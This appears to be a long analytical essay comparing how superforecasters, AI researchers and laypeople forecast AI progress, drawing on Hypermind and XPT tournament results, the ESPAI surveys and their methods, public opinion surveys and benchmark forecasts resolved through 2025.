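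The MATH error in 2022 was so large partly because of chance timing. Google published Minerva, the model that raised the record from about 7% to 50%, on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, Hypermind's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Even so, the forecasters had failed to see that such a jump was possible within a year.

Better-paid generalists did not foresee it either. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. AI's score in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, so the group had seen only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be higher four years later.

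Steinhardt thought that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. He had been surprised that the forecasters expected AI to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because AI was so far from solving it. But this evidence is anecdotal, since no group of researchers had registered forecasts.

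The next round included some specialists' forecasts. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, and in Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, he compared them with other people's. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Metaculus users had expected slightly faster progress than he did, and he judged their forecasts slightly better.

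Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where the result was again far outside their range. This miss was less excusable than the earlier one, because Steinhardt had published his own forecasts a month before theirs closed and had warned that their MMLU forecast looked too low. One participant could have corrected the forecast, having learned GPT-4's score months before OpenAI released it, but deliberately stayed out of the question.

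Steinhardt also ranked the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts, placing both groups below himself and above Hypermind, with the experts ahead. This part of his ranking is indirect because the XPT had asked about 2024, not 2023, so he compared its forecasts with what Metaculus users expected in August 2023. Metaculus users saw a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts', though each group had given its own figure only a 5% chance of being exceeded. On MATH, the chances were 25% for the superforecasters' 95th percentile and 15% for the experts'. The experts had better central forecasts, but they too seem to have been overconfident.

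A ranking that one of the contestants drew up from two benchmarks is weak evidence, but Steinhardt's explanation of why experts now looked better is still useful. He had thought poorly of them a year earlier because of hallway conversations, where nobody loses anything by being wrong. The XPT's experts had written down probabilities and had a small financial incentive to be accurate. This difference matters whenever someone compares a tournament's careful forecasts with remarks that experts made in interviews.

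### Were Hypermind's forecasters superforecasters?

The contest's forecasters were not superforecasters in the strict sense, although Steinhardt's ranking calls them "Hypermind superforecasters", its bottom group, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also describe them as superforecasters in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) limits the term to the top 2% from the IARPA tournament and people who did so well on Good Judgment's public platform that the company later added them to its pool.

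Only the XPT gives direct evidence about how well superforecasters predict AI progress. Hypermind recruited its own forecasters and did not require them to be superforecasters, though some may have been, since at least one person took part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT. The contest's failures are those of one platform's paid crowd, and Steinhardt later doubted that the crowd was very good at AI questions or had tried hard enough. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made the forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were.

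### The XPT

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Both groups received the same 172 questions over the same months, so the XPT avoids most of the problems with the comparison between Good Judgment and the intelligence analysts.

Participants first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they could read each other's reasoning and revise their forecasts. The organisers paid for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Questions about the distant future would resolve too late to pay for accuracy, so the organisers paid participants for predicting what others would forecast. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, despite four months of discussion, the generalists and specialists did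 not change each other's views much. This disappointed the organisers, but it kept the two sets of forecasts distinct enough to compare.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

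Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which would put them at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Differences in effort may explain some of the gap, because the public answered a survey while the participants had months to read and argue. Many people also struggle to express small chances as numbers. When researchers asked the public about human extinction in odds instead of percentages, the estimates fell about a millionfold, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

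Individual forecasters in both groups, however, did not beat the two simple baselines. The XPT is therefore strong evidence that both groups forecast better than the public, but it gives no reason to prefer one group to the other on technology in general.

### The XPT's forecasts of AI

On AI, the experts were clearly less wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to what happened on four questions. Three were about benchmark scores, including QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts, and one was about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

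| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups had thought all four AI outcomes unlikely. If each row is scored as a yes-or-no event, the experts did better than the superforecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.58 against 0.82, but both scores are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

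Both groups also predicted the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million. The experts' median was about $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Both were already out of date, though the experts' was much closer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that a 2023 leak put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished in 2022, at $63 million. Some forecasters who gave lower figures argued that training costs had been steady at about $10 million for several years and that companies were cutting back.

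The superforecasters underestimated AI progress partly because they missed a recent result. In the first stage of the XPT, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they had heard of Minerva. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Hypermind's poor forecasts on MATH as a reason not to underestimate AI again.

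Another part was distrust of promises about AI, a rule of thumb that usually works. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, found that many of the others saw the recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. People had repeatedly promised too much from AI over 75 years, so distrust was a sensible starting point. It went wrong in 2022 because an unusual amount of evidence against it had just arrived.

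However, not all the experts were AI specialists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts forecast when advanced AI would exist, and only nine of those experts specialised in AI. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, but he saw only a small part of the tournament because the organisers had split it into groups.

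The experts who stayed may also not have been typical. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement think that powerful AI could arrive soon and be dangerous. People who already expected rapid progress would have done well on these questions whether or not they understood the technology.

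One result suggests that knowledge of AI was not the main reason the experts and superforecasters disagreed. The nine AI specialists and the experts as a whole gave the same median date for advanced AI, 2046, while the superforecasters' median was 2060. The agreement could be a coincidence, since there were only nine specialists, and they are also counted in the larger group. But if technical knowledge had driven the forecasts, the specialists' median should have differed from that of the experts on nuclear war and pandemics.

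Karger and colleagues provide some evidence that general alarm about AI doesn't fully explain why the experts did better on the questions that have resolved. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

### Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The olympiad question attracted more forecasters than any of the benchmarks. High-school students in the contest try to solve six hard problems, worth seven points each, over two days. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal that year.

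The most famous forecasts about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) came from two people who had argued for years about how suddenly AI would improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, expected sudden jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected smoother progress. They looked for a question on which they disagreed, and Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025 at more than 16%. Christiano put it at 8% and gave a 4% chance of AI solving the hardest problem on the paper, as quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money site Manifold.

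Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so he would gain one "bit" of credit (the base-2 logarithm of 2) if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would gain only about 0.13 bits, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Yudkowsky won, but at 16% he too had thought the event unlikely, and one win under these terms is modest evidence for his wider views. Both men had studied AI for many years, so the result is not a case of a layman beating an expert.

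| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Early 2022 | AI capable of gold by end of 2025 | More than 16% |
| Christiano | February 2022 | Gold by 2025 | 8% |
| Metaculus users | July 2022 | Time until gold | About 7 years |
| XPT superforecasters | By October 2022 | Gold by 2025 | 2.3% |
| XPT domain experts | By October 2022 | Gold by 2025 | 8.6% |
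| Manifold traders | July 2024 | Gold by end of 2025 | 69% |

Metaculus users had expected to wait about ten years. After Minerva's result, they cut their estimate to about seven, which pointed to 2029. That was still four years too late, so they resembled the XPT's participants more than their good record on MATH and MMLU would suggest.

The Manifold price looks far better than any forecast from 2022, but it came after Google DeepMind had announced that its system had reached silver-medal standard. Gold looked close by then, so a fair comparison would need the superforecasters' forecasts from the same week. Traders still gave reasons for doubt in the last months, in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One worried that the organisers might choose problems that were hard for AI, or that the leading companies might not put much effort into the contest.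 Another expected that models would pass the 2025 paper only after training on its published solutions, and that a company might then claim to have filtered them out.

Other forecasts sound similar but concern different events. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave 2025 a 17% chance and 2026 a 32% chance, when users already knew that nobody had won in 2024. That prize requires a publicly shared model, and the systems that reached gold in July 2025 were private, so a low forecast for the prize was compatible with a high forecast for gold. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet its author made with the technologist Michael Vassar after the release of GPT-4. It was a good bet, but nobody can turn it into a probability without the odds.

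### How the experts' lead on AI fits with overall parity

Two groups can be equally accurate over 38 questions and still differ widely on four of them. If the experts led by half a standard deviation on each of four questions, the superforecasters would match them overall with a lead of only 0.06 standard deviations on each of the other 34. In the actual results, the superforecasters were closer to the outcomes on hydrogen and air capture, where the experts had been more optimistic.

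The experts' lead may also reflect general optimism about technology rather than special insight into language models. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. AI then advanced faster than either group predicted, and climate technology more slowly. A forecaster who was more optimistic about all technology would have had the same mixture of wins and losses. However, different experts answered the two sets of questions, so the pattern does not come from the same people being optimistic about both fields.

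The four AI outcomes also amount to far fewer than four independent tests. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all measure what language models can do with text, and the same few models set records on several such benchmarks. OpenAI's result at the olympiad also came from a later language model. If the outcomes were independent, one could multiply the ratios in the table of XPT forecasts, and the combined outcome would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If all four instead reflect a single surprise, the speed at which language models improved, the combined ratio should be closer to the ratio for one question, between two and four.

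Chance also affected the details. If both olympiad systems had scored one point fewer, they would have won silver, and the 2.3% and 8.6% forecasts would have looked about equally good. The experts would still have led on the three benchmarks, but those three are the most closely related of the four.

According to a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, there was little or no difference between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores for 2030. The superforecasters expected AI to reach high scores only a few years later than the experts did, so the difference in timing affected their forecasts for 2024 much more than those for 2030.

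These results therefore support at most a fairly small advantage for AI experts over generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, stresses that both groups underestimated AI, and found them equally accurate overall. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

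More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, a wider relative gap than on any of the four outcomes so far. The answer will again depend largely on how fast language models improve, and this time also on Bostrom's judgment.

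## Surveys of AI researchers and the public on future milestones

Tournaments attract people who enjoy forecasting and have months to spend on it. Surveys collect quicker answers from many more people, including researchers who would never enter a tournament. They also cover questions too distant for a tournament to score, such as when machines will be able to do every human job.

### A famous finding and a spreadsheet error

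Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known comparison of experts' and non-experts' predicted dates for human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They studied 95 predictions going back to 1950, more than a third of which put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, which suggested that AI researchers had no special insight into the question.

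Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, pointed out that their published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. They had used a column recording how each person arrived at the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who argued from a model of computing power could therefore count as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, the groups did differ, and researchers who specialised in general-purpose AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers.

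The 15-to-25-year pattern doesn't depend on that column, and it reflects badly on everyone, since forecasters in the 1960s and those in the 2000s can't both have been right that human-level AI was about twenty years away.

Published predictions come disproportionately from people with something striking to say. Surveys reduce this problem because researchers choose beforehand whom to ask. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the typical respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. But some of the people invited had attended conferences on general-purpose AI, so the sample probably had a higher share of enthusiasts than the field as a whole.

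### Who answers the surveys

The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts first ran in 2016. AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach from a list of authors who recently published at leading AI conferences. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question is about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both are about what is feasible, even if nobody has adopted it yet.

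| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of all tasks | Even chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The first two rounds drew researchers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round drew them from six publication venues. A fourth round surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024, and its results came out in 2026 (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*).

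When only 15% of people respond to a survey, they may differ from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. But in 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia, who expected HLMI sooner than others, were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to take part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A fully representative sample might therefore have given a somewhat earlier date. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations also took part less often, at 69% of the average rate.

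A bigger weakness is how little thought went into the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than humans. The whole questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, and everyone who completes it can claim $50 regardless of how accurate their forecasts turn out to be. The researchers also had to discard some answers from 206 of 2,752 people who gave an event a lower chance of happening by a later year than by an earlier one. Anything that happens by 2033 has also happened by 2043, so the later probability can't be lower.

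The respondents are experts on how AI works, but few have studied how fast it will improve. AI Impacts itself advises treating the dates as rough estimates.

### How three answers become a date

Each survey respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, rather than a full probability distribution. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI).

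Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve, from a family called the gamma distribution, gives that person's probability *F* that the milestone will be feasible by any year *t*. They then average the curves of all *n* respondents:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, not the typical researcher's own date. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 60% and 0%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2050, although the middle researcher thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then.

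*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) checked how much these steps affect the 2023 results. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve raised this to 99.98%. Yet more flexible curves hardly changed the overall results.

The averaging matters more, especially for occupations, because researchers are deeply divided about them. For years such as 2080 and 2100, many put the chance of full automation near zero and many others put it near 100%. Averaging these answers produces a very flat curve that represents neither group. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the curve for occupations reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. On a curve this flat, lowering the average probability by a few percentage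 points can delay the 50% date by decades.

This helps explain why the date for all occupations rose from 2136 to 2164 and then fell to 2116. Because the curve is so flat, the 48-year drop may reflect only a modest shift in expert opinion.

### How wording moves the date

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks. In the 2023 round, the date for all occupations was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for all tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

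The survey randomly assigned people to the two questions, so the 1,714 who answered about tasks and the 774 who answered about occupations shouldn't differ much in their real opinions. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and one asking for a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

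Smaller changes to the question also affect forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of arriving, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they asked for the chance of HLMI by given years, the combined answers put an even chance 34 years away.

The inconsistency is clearest in the individual answers. The median respondent said the chance of HLMI would reach 50% in 20 years, but when respondents were asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. The median answer for the chance that all occupations would be automated within 20 years was 2%.

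Adamczewski proposes combining the questions on tasks and occupations, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He recommends quoting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103, instead of that single year. The range is less misleading than 2047 alone, which the press has reported far more often than 2116. But if the two questions describe nearly the same event, most of the difference between the answers is error, and averaging them doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

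These wording effects are much larger than most differences between groups of forecasters. In the XPT, superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than experts'. An apparently harmless change of wording can shift researchers' own answers by several times that much, so comparing the public's answer to one question with researchers' answer to another is weak evidence of who knows more.

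### The 13-year shift

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. A separate team that surveyed researchers in 2019 had also arrived at 2060, although it had changed the definition. (One of its members, commenting on *2022 ai expert survey results*, explained that people who had also taken part in 2016 received the original question again.)

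The 2022 survey closed in August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. The 2023 survey included four extra venues, but respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest, so a change in who took part doesn't explain the shift between the two surveys. The shift was also too large to be chance.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date moved by one year. The changes are more alike as a proportion of the time remaining. A task that researchers in 2022 expected in eight years was typically expected in about six years in 2023, a quarter less. The forecast wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24.

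Revising a forecast after ChatGPT was reasonable, but the timing suggests that many respondents had paid little attention to earlier evidence. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could already write passable essays and simple code. Yet the forecast date for HLMI in the 2022 survey was almost the same as in 2016. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks across the two surveys and found that researchers in 2022 expected 15 of them later than researchers in 2016 had.

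### Grading the milestones

Nobody can check the HLMI forecasts yet, but AI has reached some of the narrower milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), the paper on the 2016 round, reports forecasts for 32 tasks. The table shows several of those forecasts, one from the 2024 round, and one researcher's forecast for Go.

| Milestone | Forecast made in | Even chance by | Year reached | Error |
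|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a top Go professional | 2014 (Rémi Coulom) | About 2024 | 2016 | 8 years too late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 | 1 year too late |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
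| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too late |
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best players | 2016 | 2019 | Not by 2019 | Too early |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2022 | Too early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2022 | Too early |

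AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, before that year's survey began, though press reports have counted Go among the survey's misses. Respondents were estimating when AI would beat the best players after training on no more games than those players had played, and their answer was about 2034. A leading player may play tens of thousands of games in a lifetime, whereas AlphaGo had played many millions against itself. Individual specialists did underestimate how soon a program would beat a top player. Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed in 2014 that it would take perhaps ten years.

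The largest errors are in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median researcher in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve one until about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven when OpenAI published an AI solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

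Measuring a forecast's error in years can exaggerate how surprised the forecaster should be, because an even chance by 2050 leaves room for an earlier date. Suppose researchers in 2016 had thought that AI had the same chance each year of matching the best Putnam entrants until it succeeded. An even chance by 2050 then implies about an 18% chance by late 2025. On the same assumption, the 2054 date implies only about a 4% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by September 2026. The second forecast was therefore much worse, although the errors were similar, at 25 and 28 years. It was also made more recently, by researchers who knew that AI had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad five months earlier.

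The milestones that came later than forecast are also hard to judge, because the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it tried. No leading laboratory made a serious effort at Angry Birds, so a program's failure to beat the best players in 2019 doesn't prove that the task was infeasible. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, above 99.8% of ranked players, but it didn't work from a video of the screen, and DeepMind then moved on to other projects.

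Laundry is stronger evidence of over-optimism, because many companies would like to sell a robot that folds it. A leading system in 2022 folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, far slower than a shop assistant. The contrast with mathematics resembles the results of old audits of technology predictions, in which forecasts about information did better than forecasts about physical things. But the researchers' dates were too late for software and too early for robots, so applying a single correction to all of them wouldn't have helped.

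The table can't show how often researchers were too early or too late overall. A milestone they expected in 2050 can count as an error today only if it has already happened. Patrick Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) partly avoids this problem by grading the whole list of narrow tasks as of early 2023. By his count, researchers had expected nine milestones by then and ten had happened. Making all the forecast dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score.

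Levermore's conclusion that the researchers had done fairly well is generous. Their Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They were about right on how many milestones would be reached but not very good at predicting which would come first. Levermore graded the forecasts in early 2023, before AI's largest advances in mathematics, so the same exercise today would show more forecasts that were too slow.

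The later rounds also included more practical tasks. In 2023, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and also of downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help by then. Coding agents can already do both, which is consistent with these forecasts.

### The public's early dates

No group of laypeople answered the 2016 list of tasks, so researchers' errors on it don't show that the public would have done better. Laypeople did forecast human-level AI in two surveys from the same period, and in both they gave much earlier dates than researchers.

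Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of being developed by 2028. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave it a 50% chance by 2061.

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Zhang and Dafoe asked when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human today. ESPAI's definition covered every task and also required machines to be cheaper. A machine that beats the typical worker at 95% of tasks might meet the first definition but would fail the second.

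The question format may also have made the public's answers earlier. Respondents chose a probability range for each of 2028, 2038 and 2068. Someone with no opinion might pick the middle range, "equally likely as unlikely", for the first year listed. That would put their even chance at 2028 whatever they believed about AI, or at 2050 if the list had started there.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, avoided both problems in an early 2017 survey, described in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018). He gave AI experts, roboticists and lay readers the same definition, a computer that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. He asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, instead of offering years. The 548 non-experts were readers of an article about AI on the news site The Conversation.

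| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Roboticists | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Lay readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The lay readers' 50% date was still 22 years earlier than the AI experts', so differences in wording can't explain the whole gap. They were also more confident, with 34 years between their 10% and 90% dates compared with 74 for the AI experts. But people who read and respond to an article about AI are probably more interested in it than the average person, so they don't represent the public as a whole.

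Walsh also asked all three groups which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. Non-experts picked about 37 on average, and the two expert groups around 30. The groups were fairly close on these concrete questions about particular jobs, and disagreed much less than they did about when human-level AI would arrive.

#### Knowledge or a loose reading

The public's dates look more plausible now than they did at the time. By 2023 researchers' date for HLMI had moved to 2047, closer to the lay readers' 2039 than to the 2061 that Walsh's AI experts gave, even though the researchers' definition was harder to satisfy. If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, the lay readers will have been closer than most experts were in 2017.

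Even if laypeople's forecasts were closer, that would not prove that they knew more. A layperson who had heard that computers beat people at chess and Go might picture a machine that seems clever in conversation, ignore plumbing and nursing, and give an early date because the imagined machine was easier to build. Zhang and Dafoe's survey gives some reason to suspect this. Most respondents thought that virtual assistants and driverless cars used AI, but not Google Search or Google Translate, which did. People who don't recognise AI in products they use every day are unlikely to have a detailed view of how fast it is progressing.

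To tell whether a forecast reflects knowledge or a loose reading of the question, researchers could ask respondents to describe what the machine in the question can do and say whether one already exists. Anyone who thinks one does is answering a different question. Researchers could also randomly assign respondents a strict or loose definition. Respondents who understand the difference should give later dates under the strict definition, while those reacting to the general idea of clever machines should give nearly the same dates under either.

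Another test is to ask about technologies that progress at different speeds. Laypeople who know that language models are improving quickly should give early dates for AI writing essays and later dates for AI folding laundry. If they give early dates for both, and for fusion power and flying cars too, they are probably optimistic about all technology or answering with round numbers that feel near.

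The most direct test uses questions with precise definitions and short deadlines, and on these the public hasn't looked unusually well informed. Todd reports that the public, including LEAP's lay respondents, expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. If people had given early dates in 2017 and 2018 because they understood how fast AI was improving, we would expect high forecasts for benchmark scores too. The comparison isn't perfect, because different people took part several years later and many may never have heard of the benchmarks. Still, it makes a loose reading of the questions the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

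### The same questions about COVID-19

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), by Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter of the University of Cambridge, provides a cleaner comparison because both groups answered the same questions in the same month. In April 2020, the researchers asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 British laypeople to make four numerical predictions about the COVID-19 situation by the end of the year.

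One question was how many people in the UK would die of the disease by then. The median expert expected 30,000 deaths and the median layperson 25,000. About 75,000 people died, so both estimates were far too low, and the experts' was only slightly closer.

The experts were much better at judging their own uncertainty. Recchia and colleagues asked everyone for a range that had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the laypeople's only 12%. Two people could have the same best guess and still differ on this measure, since a range of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths would have contained the true figure and a range of 20,000 to 30,000 would not.

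Skill with numbers explains little of this advantage. The ranges given by laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test contained the answer 16% of the time. The experts presumably knew how widely epidemics can vary and how unreliable the early data were. They were still overconfident, but far less so than the laypeople.

The result counts against the idea that laypeople generally match experts on identical questions, but it covers only one epidemic. A second wave in the autumn increased both infections and deaths, so anyone who did not expect it was likely to get several of the four questions wrong.

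## Forecasts of AI progress made since late 2024

Researchers' predictions of when human-level AI will arrive may take decades to check. But since late 2024, several groups have forecast what AI would score on benchmarks within a year or two, or how much AI companies would earn, and many of those forecasts have resolved. AI improved unusually quickly in this period, so anyone who expected fast progress was likely to forecast well, whatever their reasons.

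### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024 AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 participants came mainly through the social network X and AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Most respondents therefore weren't laypeople, but they were much more junior than the experts governments usually consult. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

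| Benchmark | Contents | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Hundreds of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real programming problems in Python | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
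| OSWorld | 361 simple computer tasks, such as duplicating slides | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the AI starts from, and 1 is a standard set by human experts.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two benchmarks. It was far more accurate than a forecast of no change from the existing record on every benchmark except SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9.

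The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because early and late respondents erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when the previous record was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before that announcement and about 10% too high after it.

In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42% of the test's problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Epoch AI reports that scores are higher across the board on the corrected version (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best model of late 2025 would presumably have scored more than 40.7% on that version, which would have made the forecast look too low.

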